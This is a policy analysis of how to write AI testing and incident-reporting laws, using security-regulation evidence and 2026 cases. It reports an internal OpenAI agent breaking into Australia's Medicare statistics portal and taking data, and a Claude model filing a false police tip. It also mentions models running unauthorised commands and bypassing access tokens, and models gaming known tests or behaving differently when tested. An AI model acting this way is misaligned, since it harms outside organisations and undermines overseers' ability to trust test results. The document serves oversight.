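| Customers mostly stay after a breach | Poorly | The studies cover ordinary breaches, and a disaster could turn customers against the whole industry |

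## Writing a testing mandate for AI developers

The findings from security regulation that apply best to AI concern plans that nobody follows and auditors who go easy on their clients. Both problems depend heavily on how a law is worded. A legislature in a hurry might pass this clause: "A frontier developer shall maintain a testing programme for its models and certify annually that it has done so." A developer could comply by running one easy test a year and signing a form. The clause doesn't specify what to test for, who does the testing, who pays the testers, what they can see, what happens if a model fails, who answers for a false certificate, or how the tests change as models improve.

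### Named tests or the developer's own plan

A law can name the tests, name only the dangers, or leave both to the developer, as California's SB 53 does. It requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and check their models against them, and to summarise the results when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

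The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, lists four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, attacks on computer systems, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The developer must assess its model for each but chooses most of the methods. The SAFE AI Act draft would go further by requiring models to meet the government's own safety standards.

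The security record offers only weak guidance on whether a mandate should name specific tests or leave the choice to the developer. Naming specific measures did not distinguish the rules that seem to have worked from the others. But some firms certified for managing risk lacked basic protections, so leaving everything to the developer is risky. A reasonable compromise is to name the dangers in the statute, have the regulator keep a short list of minimum tests for each, and require the developer to assess other foreseeable dangers itself. An inspector can then at least check whether the developer ran the listed tests.

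The law must also say when to test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that for risks from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. A company may use a model internally long before selling it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would cover this period by also requiring tests before internal use.

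### Who runs the tests

The developer can test early and knows its model best, but it has the most to lose from a bad result. The EU code therefore also requires independent outside testers, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified tester. The second exception is broad while few qualified testers exist.

Among the federal bills, the SAFE AI Act draft would use government evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would use independent verification organisations. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

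The security evidence modestly favours government testers. Mitch and colleagues judged that government inspection was the approach most likely to achieve compliance, and close supervision may explain the favourable result for New York's Part 500. However, experience with the Orange Book showed that expert government testers can fail if products change faster than they can be certified.

The tester's capacity may matter more than which institution does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule making release depend on a test binds developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent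 than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The government would still have to hire many of its testers away from the developers.

A mandate can also divide the work. The developer would run every required test, and outsiders would repeat a sample of those tests without notice and add tests of their own.

### Who chooses and pays the outside tester

The evidence is strongest on this decision, although it comes from pollution audits in Gujarat. Auditors there reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them and someone checked their work.

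Current American practice is closer to the old Gujarat system. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the White House's December deadline for hiring auditors. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract, even if the audit were never completed.

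Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let developers pay their evaluators only if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator who finds too many problems. A stronger clause would have the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

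Random assignment will do little if only two or three organisations are qualified, because the same people will meet the same companies every year. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Applying those rules now might leave nobody to do the work, which is a good argument for government testers.

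### What the tester can see

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how limited access restricts an outside check. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, saw only the company's own report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

In the section of its report that the reviewers examined, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment does little expected harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them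 think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' limited access probably explains part of the difficulty. Someone with only the company's report can check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but can't look for evidence the company missed. Anthropic also concedes in its report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, it may not be low for the next model.

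Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

| | October review | November review | Six embedded staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Jurkovic and colleagues | METR | 春夏冬 |
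| What METR could see | The internal risk report | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Internal tools and systems |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any of it | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | No veto over the risk analysis |

A developer that disliked a review could use a veto like the one in October, and readers would never know the review existed. New York City has had trouble enforcing Local Law 144 without a power to demand records, which is moderate evidence for a legal right of access.

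The EU already has broader powers. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. For monitoring after release, the code of practice calls on developers to give some independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. An American clause should also cover logs of internal use, past incidents and interviews with staff.

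### What a bad result leads to

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, like Local Law 144, set no minimum test result. The developer's framework explains how test results affect its decisions, so a developer with a lenient framework can follow it and still release nearly anything.

The federal proposals differ in who must prove what:

- **MONITOR Act.** A developer would need approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.
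- **SAFE AI Act draft.** The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and would get emergency powers almost at once. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as a response to "a serious and immediate danger".
- **Anthropic's draft.** The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

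METR's October review illustrates why the burden of proof matters. Its reviewers thought the risk was low but could not confidently rule out misalignment. A regulator with only that review could not show an imminent risk of 50 deaths, so Anthropic's draft would let the model go on sale. Under an approval rule, the regulator could ask for better evidence first. In many difficult cases, the results will probably neither clear the model nor prove it dangerous.

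The record of security regulation provides almost no evidence for choosing between these rules. Under any of them, the regulator should decide in advance which test results count as failure and judge whether a model has failed. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written and applied. The regulator also needs a deadline for its decision, or a short-staffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months.

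A testing mandate should also start an evaluator's deadline for reporting an imminent risk when the evaluator first has good reason to believe that the risk exists. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours, counted from the end of their assessment. An evaluator who found the risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could lawfully wait five weeks to report it.

### Who signs

A certificate that a "testing programme" exists is hard to prove false. Part 500's certificate is better because executives who can't certify compliance must admit it in writing. The hospital attestations are moderate evidence that requiring people to sign for specific actions can change what they do when money depends on it, but nobody has measured what an executive's personal signature adds.

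SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework, but they do not require a yearly certificate. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both California and New York, and New York's rises to $3 million for later violations. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines on general-purpose model developers, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

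The certificate should consist of checkable facts, such as the date of each test, the access the outside team received, and what the company did about each failure. The mandate should also penalize executives much less for admitting a missed test than for lying about it.

### Keeping the tests current

If a legislature wrote the tests into the statute, only the legislature could change them. The FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. More than four months later, it is still not law. Agencies can be slow too. The FTC took 18 years to add specific measures to the Safeguards Rule. That delay is clear evidence that rules fall behind, but no study has measured how many breaches it caused.

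At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. SB 53 has large developers review their frameworks once a year, and the EU code generally has them update the report on their most capable models every six months. To keep tests current, a mandate could let the regulator change its list of tests by public notice and make every test lapse after a year unless the regulator renews it.

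The regulator should publish the dangers it tests for and the thresholds but keep some of the tests secret, because a developer can train a model to pass a known test. Models may also behave differently when tested, so a good result does not prove that a model is safe.

### The weak clause, rewritten

The table rewrites the opening clause one decision at a time. The costs are invented, and are for a developer that trains four major models a year, pays $2,000 for an expert's working day, and gains $5 million a day in revenue from each new model. A year has 220 working days.

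| Decision | New wording | Yearly cost to the developer | Support from security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | "shall test each model before internal use and before release, for each listed danger, using at least the regulator's current tests" | 60 days' work per model: $480,000 | Weak |
| Tester | "an outside team shall repeat a sample of the tests and add its own" | Six people full time: $2.64 million | Moderate |
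| Choice and pay | "the regulator shall assign the team and pay it from a levy on developers" | 10% extra for administration: $264,000 | Strong, but from pollution control |
| Access | "the team shall have the same access as the developer's own risk staff, and the developer may not veto its findings" | Two engineers to help the team: $880,000 | Moderate |
| Consequence | "a developer whose model crosses a threshold shall not release it until the regulator, which has 30 days to decide, accepts the remedy" | One model in ten waits 30 days: $60 million | Almost none |
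| Signature | "the chief executive and the head of safety shall certify each of these facts or state which are untrue" | 50 days' work: $100,000 | Moderate |
| Updating | "each test lapses after 12 months unless the regulator renews it" | A fifth of the cost of five regulatory staff: $440,000 | Moderate on delay, none on breaches |

Apart from delays, the mandate would cost each developer about $4.8 million a year. Delays would cost an expected $60 million a year for a developer that releases four models annually, if each has a one-in-ten chance of failing and a failure delays release by 30 days at $5 million a day. The cost would be lower if customers postponed purchases instead of cancelling them. A legislature that won't accept delays could adopt the rest of the mandate and still get much better information, but developers could then ignore the test results.

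The total of about $65 million would be worth paying if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 15,000, but nobody knows whether it would.

The delay also determines how large the penalty for lying must be. A developer that hides a failed test avoids a 30-day delay and gains $150 million. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the penalty must exceed $300 million to make lying unprofitable. A $1 million penalty would not be enough even if discovery were certain, though fear for its reputation might still deter the developer. The EU's 3% limit would reach $300 million only for a company with at least $10 billion in revenue. If better access raised the chance of discovery to 90%, the necessary penalty would fall to about $167 million.

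### Objections

The most obvious objection to a testing mandate is its cost. A few million dollars is little to a company that trains frontier models but could ruin a small one, so the heaviest duties should have a revenue threshold like the RAISE Act's $500 million. The objection that testing delays releases is harder to answer, because a rival outside the law's reach can release its model in the meantime. A drafter can reduce the delay, but not remove it, by having outside tests start while the developer is still finishing the model.

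Testers with broad access could also leak trade secrets or details of dangerous capabilities, and thieves might find them an easier target than the developer. Anthropic gave METR's six staff company hardware and office space, which suggests that much of the sensitive material can stay on the developer's systems. Plaintiffs could obtain testers' records in lawsuits, so testers may be as reluctant as cyber insurers were to write down what they find. The law could protect their working papers and still let plaintiffs obtain their conclusions, although that would deprive some victims of useful evidence.

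Gyges warns of false reassurance, arguing that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, is not meaningfully independent of it, and has only authority that the company can revoke. A statute can give testers authority that developers can't revoke and pay for more staff, but independence will take longer because the field is small. Even a fully independent tester might lend official credibility to a bad test. The law should therefore require testers to state what they could not rule out, as METR's October reviewers did, and forbid developers from advertising a passed test as proof that a model is safe.

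The remaining objection is that a mandate will lock in today's testing methods. Making the tests expire only partly solves this. The experts in Microsoft's eight case studies agreed that early decisions about a testing regime are hard to undo, and assessors whose income depends on a test will lobby to keep it. The legislature could make the whole mandate expire after, say, five years. But if legislators then failed to agree on a replacement, the protection would disappear when models were far more capable than they are now.

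## Writing an incident-reporting and disclosure mandate for AI developers

Testing before release doesn't catch every problem, and some problems start while developers are still training and testing their models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took nearly twelve weeks to tell an organisation what a model had done to its website, and no AI law clearly required either company to tell it.

### What the AI laws require

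| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What counts | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophe; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Close to California's list | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches (in the code) |
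| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Almost nothing that developers disclosed in 2026 would reach these thresholds. The first official figures on reports under the law are due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly summary.

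### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts released in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

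OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The table shows when a report would have been due if the incident had counted under each law and the deadline had run from 12 August.

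| Deadline | Report due | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

The incident probably did not have to be reported under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code. Nobody died or was hurt, so SB 53 would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest, but OpenAI could argue that reading files on a statistics server was not serious, or that the EU AI Act doesn't cover an internal model's actions in Australia. Even if all three had applied, the reports would have gone to authorities in Sacramento, New York and Brussels, not Australia.

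Ordinary breach-notification laws don't help either, because they put the duty to notify on the organisation that lost the data. Here that was Services Australia, which didn't know about the loss.

An earlier report would have let Services Australia start fixing the flaw up to 26 days sooner, before a criminal found the same way in. That gain is modest, as the report would not have undone the breach, and a deadline that runs from discovery could not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice it.

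### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form to say it might have information about a case. Anthropic told police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

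None of the three laws would have required a report, because the tip hurt no one and damaged nothing. An earlier report would also have changed nothing in the murder case, because a spam filter stopped the tip. But no one should count on a spam filter to do that. If the tip had reached a detective, each week of delay in reporting could have meant more wasted work, and perhaps false hope for a family.

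The tip was also one of several similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or bypassed a fee or access token to reach data. A regulator that had heard of such events in July could have asked other developers to search their own records. That benefit is speculative, but it is the main reason to collect reports of incidents that did little harm.

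### How two American security rules fared

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

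Some companies responded by reporting too much. In January 2024 Microsoft used the heading for material incidents to disclose that Russian state hackers had read some employees' email, while saying that the intrusion had not materially affected its operations. Other companies made similar filings. That May, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, urged companies to use a different heading for incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet judged, so that investors could distinguish them from material ones.

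This was predictable, because a company that files unnecessarily suffers some embarrassment, while one that files late risks an enforcement case. The SEC responded by sorting the filings better and leaving the duty unchanged, which seems right. The American Bankers Association and four other groups still petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the rule.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022, the month the SEC proposed its rule. Operators of services such as power and water will have to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. But Congress left CISA to define who and what the law covers, and CISA missed its legal deadline. In July it expected to finish by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident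 reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

So the duty had produced no compulsory reports in more than four and a half years. A legislature should therefore write a working definition and deadline into an AI statute and let the regulator adjust them later. SB 53 includes both and took effect about three months after it was signed.

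### Who is told

Security research best supports a duty to notify a regulator. Kesari linked that duty to about 10% fewer identity-theft reports, though the evidence is only suggestive. The Medicare case is a reason to also notify the organisation whose system the model entered, which the AI laws do not require. That organisation can fix the flaw and check its own logs, which the regulator cannot do for it. The developer should notify both at once, even when the organisation is abroad.

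A panel of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, heard that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that fitting the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) into existing requirements received a lot of attention, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). AI developers will soon face the same problem when they report to California, New York and the EU. Legislators could let one report satisfy several laws if it meets the strictest deadline.

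Governments also have to be ready to receive the report. An address that staff check once a day is unsuitable for urgent reports, and the developer is not solely to blame when one is sent there. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), called both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind. A mandate should name a contact point that is staffed at all hours.

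### What counts as an incident

A high reporting threshold misses both 2026 cases, but a low one could overwhelm the regulator with reports because agents constantly make small mistakes. American health law offers a middle option. Hospitals must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to the health department within 60 days of discovering it, but they can log smaller breaches and report them once a year. No study has isolated the effect of this arrangement, so it is a precedent but doesn't prove that the approach works.

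An AI law could use two tiers:

- **Serious incidents.** These would include deaths, serious injuries, major damage, theft of a model, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's controls. The developer would report each one urgently.
- **Outside contacts.** These would be cases in which a model, during the developer's own training, testing or internal work, took an unauthorised or deceptive action on a system belonging to someone else. The developer would tell the owner promptly and send the regulator a monthly list.

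Near misses belong on the monthly list when the model reached a real outside system, whether or not it did any damage. The Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip would both qualify. The lower tier would exclude customers' everyday use, because otherwise developers would have to report a badly filled-in booking form. This exclusion leaves a gap, since an agent can do the same things for a customer as for its developer, and the serious tier would cover only the worst cases.

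PM&C recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards on 10 November, including breach reporting, a new regulator and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

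### The deadline and what starts it

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of hours allowed. CIRCIA's 72 hours will run from when a company reasonably believes an incident occurred. The EU code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office said its 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident occurred. An AI law should use CIRCIA's trigger, because it is harder for a company to put off having a reasonable belief that something happened than to put off deciding that an incident is material.

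A short deadline only works if the first report can be incomplete. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The EU code handles this well by having developers follow the initial report with updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

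A reporting deadline does not make a company look for incidents, and a single search can miss some, as Anthropic's first one did. A law could require developers to search the records of any model with possible internet access at least every 30 days. If OpenAI had searched on that schedule and found the Medicare breach at the last permitted moment, on 19 July, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 22 July, 50 days before the actual email. The deadline without the required searches would have produced a report 26 days before the email.

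The evidence from security for such a mandate is uneven. Studies disagree about whether fixed time limits reduce identity theft, but there is much stronger evidence that breaches go unnoticed for long periods.

### Who judges severity

States that let a firm stay silent when it thought harm unlikely had about a fifth fewer recorded breaches. Some of the unreported breaches were surely harmless, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

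Thaw argues that any law with a risk-of-harm threshold should presume that the firm must notify. The firm would then need a reason to stay silent, and doubtful cases would be reported. Kesari found that notices of low-risk breaches were associated with about 5% more identity-theft reports, which seems to count against this presumption. But those notices went to the public, who may learn to ignore them, whereas a regulator's staff can read and file low-risk reports.

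The developer should therefore make the first judgement, with a presumption in favour of reporting to the regulator, and the regulator should decide whether to warn anyone else. When a developer decides not to report, it should record its reasons and keep them for inspectors, who could then find badly reasoned decisions that a count of reports would not show. The GDPR already requires organisations to document every breach of personal data, including those they don't have to report.

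### Exemptions

Developers will probably arrange their work to qualify for any exemption, as hospitals did with encryption, so each exemption should reward something useful. SB 53's clause on deception leaves out tests designed to provoke that behaviour, which is reasonable, since a developer that looks hard for deception shouldn't have to report every time it finds some. A wider exemption for "events during evaluation" is the one most likely to undermine the law. The Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the Philadelphia tip also came from an internal exercise. The law should exempt events whose effects stayed inside the developer's own test environment, but require a report whenever a model touches somebody else's system, whatever the reason for the run.

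Some delays in disclosure are legitimate. The SEC lets a company postpone disclosure if the US attorney general finds that publicity would seriously threaten national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have taken customers' call records, and told the public in July after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. Because the attorney general decides, this exemption is harder to abuse than one based on the company's own view of the risk. An AI law can copy it for public disclosure, but there is little reason to delay a confidential report to the regulator.

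### What staff may report, and to whom

Employees knew of the Medicare breach about four weeks before the Australian government did. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they speak to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The protection generally applies if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

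These limits exclude many people and events. An engineer who sees the logs of a hacked portal may not have a risk-management job, contractors are not employees, and a break-in at a statistics website is not a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues wanted clear protections for whistleblowers, and a mandate could provide them by protecting anyone who works for the developer and reports, in good faith, an event that belongs in either tier. Whistleblowers should be able to go to the regulator without trying the internal channel first.

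The security studies did not measure the effect of whistleblower protections, so the case for these protections is that they cost little and that it is hard for outsiders to detect when companies comply only on paper.

### What the public sees, and when

SB 53 keeps individual reports out of public records and gives the public an anonymised summary each year. A yearly summary is slow for a field that changes in months, and outsiders can't use it to check whether a developer's reports match what the developer says elsewhere. Publishing breach reports in American states has made many more breaches visible, although nobody has shown that it makes breaches less common.

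Immediate publication could expose weaknesses in the affected organisations' systems. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly for this reason and partly at their request. Under a sensible schedule, the regulator and the affected organisation would get the details first. A description of each serious incident would be published once the flaw is fixed or after 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and totals from the monthly lists would be published every quarter. The 90-day limit is a judgement, and the regulator could extend it for a flaw that is unusually hard to fix.

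Each published entry should give the dates of the event, the discovery, the report to the regulator and the notice to the affected organisation. Without the date of discovery, a reader can't tell whether a developer noticed the incident late or kept quiet about it. California's large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Publishing short versions would help outsiders judge whether the incidents fit the company's own account of its risks.

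### The case against broad reporting

Overload, the usual objection to reporting mandates, should be less of a problem in frontier AI because there are far fewer companies. CIRCIA's proposed rule would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and an agency receiving reports from that many may spend its time filing them. If five frontier developers each reported 20 events a week, the regulator would receive 5,200 reports a year. At two hours each, it would need about six full-time staff to read them.

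Developers would have far more to report if the law counted suspicions instead of confirmed events. The first scan in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the company used Claude to review them. About 87 people would need a full year to spend one minute on each. The duty should therefore apply to events that the developer has confirmed or reasonably believes happened, not to everything a scanner flags.

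Companies also fear that a regulator or a plaintiff will use a report against them. A company that expects its report to become evidence will have its lawyers write it, and the regulator will learn less. Criminals can use a disclosure rule against companies too. In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV announced that it had reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the SEC's disclosure rule had not yet taken effect.

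Australia's 2024 cyber security bill, since enacted, created a limited-use obligation. It restricts what the government may do with information that companies give the National Cyber Security Coordinator, to make businesses more willing to share it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. CIRCIA similarly limits the use of reports in enforcement and keeps them out of lawsuits. American aviation regulators have gone further since the 1970s by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could adopt the limited-use rule for reports that arrive on time. The protection should cover only the report, so that a regulator or victim who proves the same facts from logs or witnesses can still act on them, and a developer cannot escape liability for a serious failure by reporting it.

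Critics also worry that a stream of reports about rogue agents may frighten people out of proportion to the harm. This worry has some basis, because both 2026 cases made headlines around the world despite doing little direct damage. But much of the anger was about the delay, and OpenAI apologised for its response as well as for the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Developers already publish some of these incidents voluntarily, but the public can't know which ones they leave out.

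## Writing the law so that its effect can be measured

Nobody designed the security laws to be studied later, so researchers have had to work around missing data. An AI law can easily avoid most of those gaps. The harder problem is that frontier developers probably have few serious incidents, so researchers can learn little from the count about whether a law worked.

### Why security laws left so little evidence

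The main American breach database began too late to provide a baseline (a measurement from before the law) for California. Even where earlier data exist, a short baseline makes the results fragile. When Kesari dropped the states whose synthetic versions matched them poorly, the estimated effect of notifying a state regulator fell from about 10% to 6%, about the same as the estimate for basic notice.

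Firms also had no common format for reporting breaches, which is why Grindal called for standardised data. Records of AI incidents already have this problem. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) used an OECD database that gathers incidents mainly from news coverage. The database held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, but many summaries were too brief to classify. The report therefore refers to a "substantial part" or a "small part" of the incidents and gives no proportions.

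States also often introduced several provisions at once (South Dakota brought in four on 1 July 2018), which made their effects hard to separate. The effects of AI laws will be even harder to separate, because the same few developers will soon be subject to California, New York and Illinois law at the same time. Researchers will therefore not be able to compare states, which is the method that made the breach research possible.

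### How many incidents a study needs

Suppose frontier developers have 20 serious incidents a year between them, and a law cuts the number by a quarter, to 15. If incidents happen independently and at random, the variance of a yearly count is about equal to the count. The standard error of the difference between the year before the law and the year after is therefore √(20 + 15), or about 6. The expected fall is 5, so a study comparing the two years would detect it about one time in eight.

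For an 80% chance of detection, the fall has to be 2.8 times its standard error. If *N* is the number of incidents in the earlier period and *r* is the fraction that the law prevents, then

*r* × *N* = 2.8 × √(*N* + (1 − *r*) × *N*), which gives *N* = 7.84 × (2 − *r*) ÷ *r*²

For a law that cuts incidents by a quarter, *N* is about 220. At 20 incidents a year, measuring that cut takes 11 years of data from before the law and 11 years from after it.

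| Cut in incidents | Incidents needed before the law | Time on each side at 20 a year | Time on each side at 500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 74 years | 3 years |
| 25% | 220 | 11 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 47 | 2.4 years | 5 weeks |

No legislature will wait 22 years for a result, so the practical choice is to count minor incidents and near misses too. If there were 500 of those a year, a study could detect the same cut with about five months of data from before the law takes effect and five months from after.

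That estimate is optimistic in one respect, because minor incidents come in clusters. One badly configured test can send a model into dozens of outside systems. If each mistake produces five incidents, 500 incidents amount to only 100 independent events, and the study needs about 2.2 years on each side.

The count also has to allow for growth in use. Suppose AI agents work 100 million hours in one year, with 500 incidents, and 200 million hours in a later year, with 750. Incidents have risen by half, but the rate per hour has fallen by a quarter. If the law requires reports of incidents but not of hours, this improvement will look like a failure.

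The larger problem is that minor incidents may not rise and fall with serious ones. Suppose 480 of the 500 are minor, and the law leads developers to block careless visits to outside websites. Minor incidents fall by 30%, but the 20 serious ones, which come from models deliberately evading controls, don't change. The total falls to 356, and a study would count this as a 29% improvement in safety. A partial remedy is to record the cause of every incident and give most weight to minor incidents whose causes could also produce a serious one. If 200 of the 500 are of this kind, the study needs 1.1 years of data both before and after the law takes effect, or more if the incidents cluster.

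Catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to show whether the law prevents them. If the law cut a developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, a study would need about 47 catastrophes from before the law to detect the change, and one developer would take about 23,500 years to have that many.

### A baseline and a common format

The simplest way to get a baseline is to start the reporting duty before the other duties. A year of reports would be enough for the common minor incidents and would give developers time to get used to reporting, so that the reporting effect doesn't distort the later comparison. Illinois's audits start a year after its act takes effect, so any incident reports it receives in 2027 will predate the audits and may give it a partial baseline by accident.

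AI developers can also reconstruct past incidents from logs, which most breached retailers could not do. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts after its first incidents. A law could require developers to keep their logs from the year before the duties begin and search them with the same method they use afterwards. Otherwise, a better search in the second year would look like a rise in incidents.

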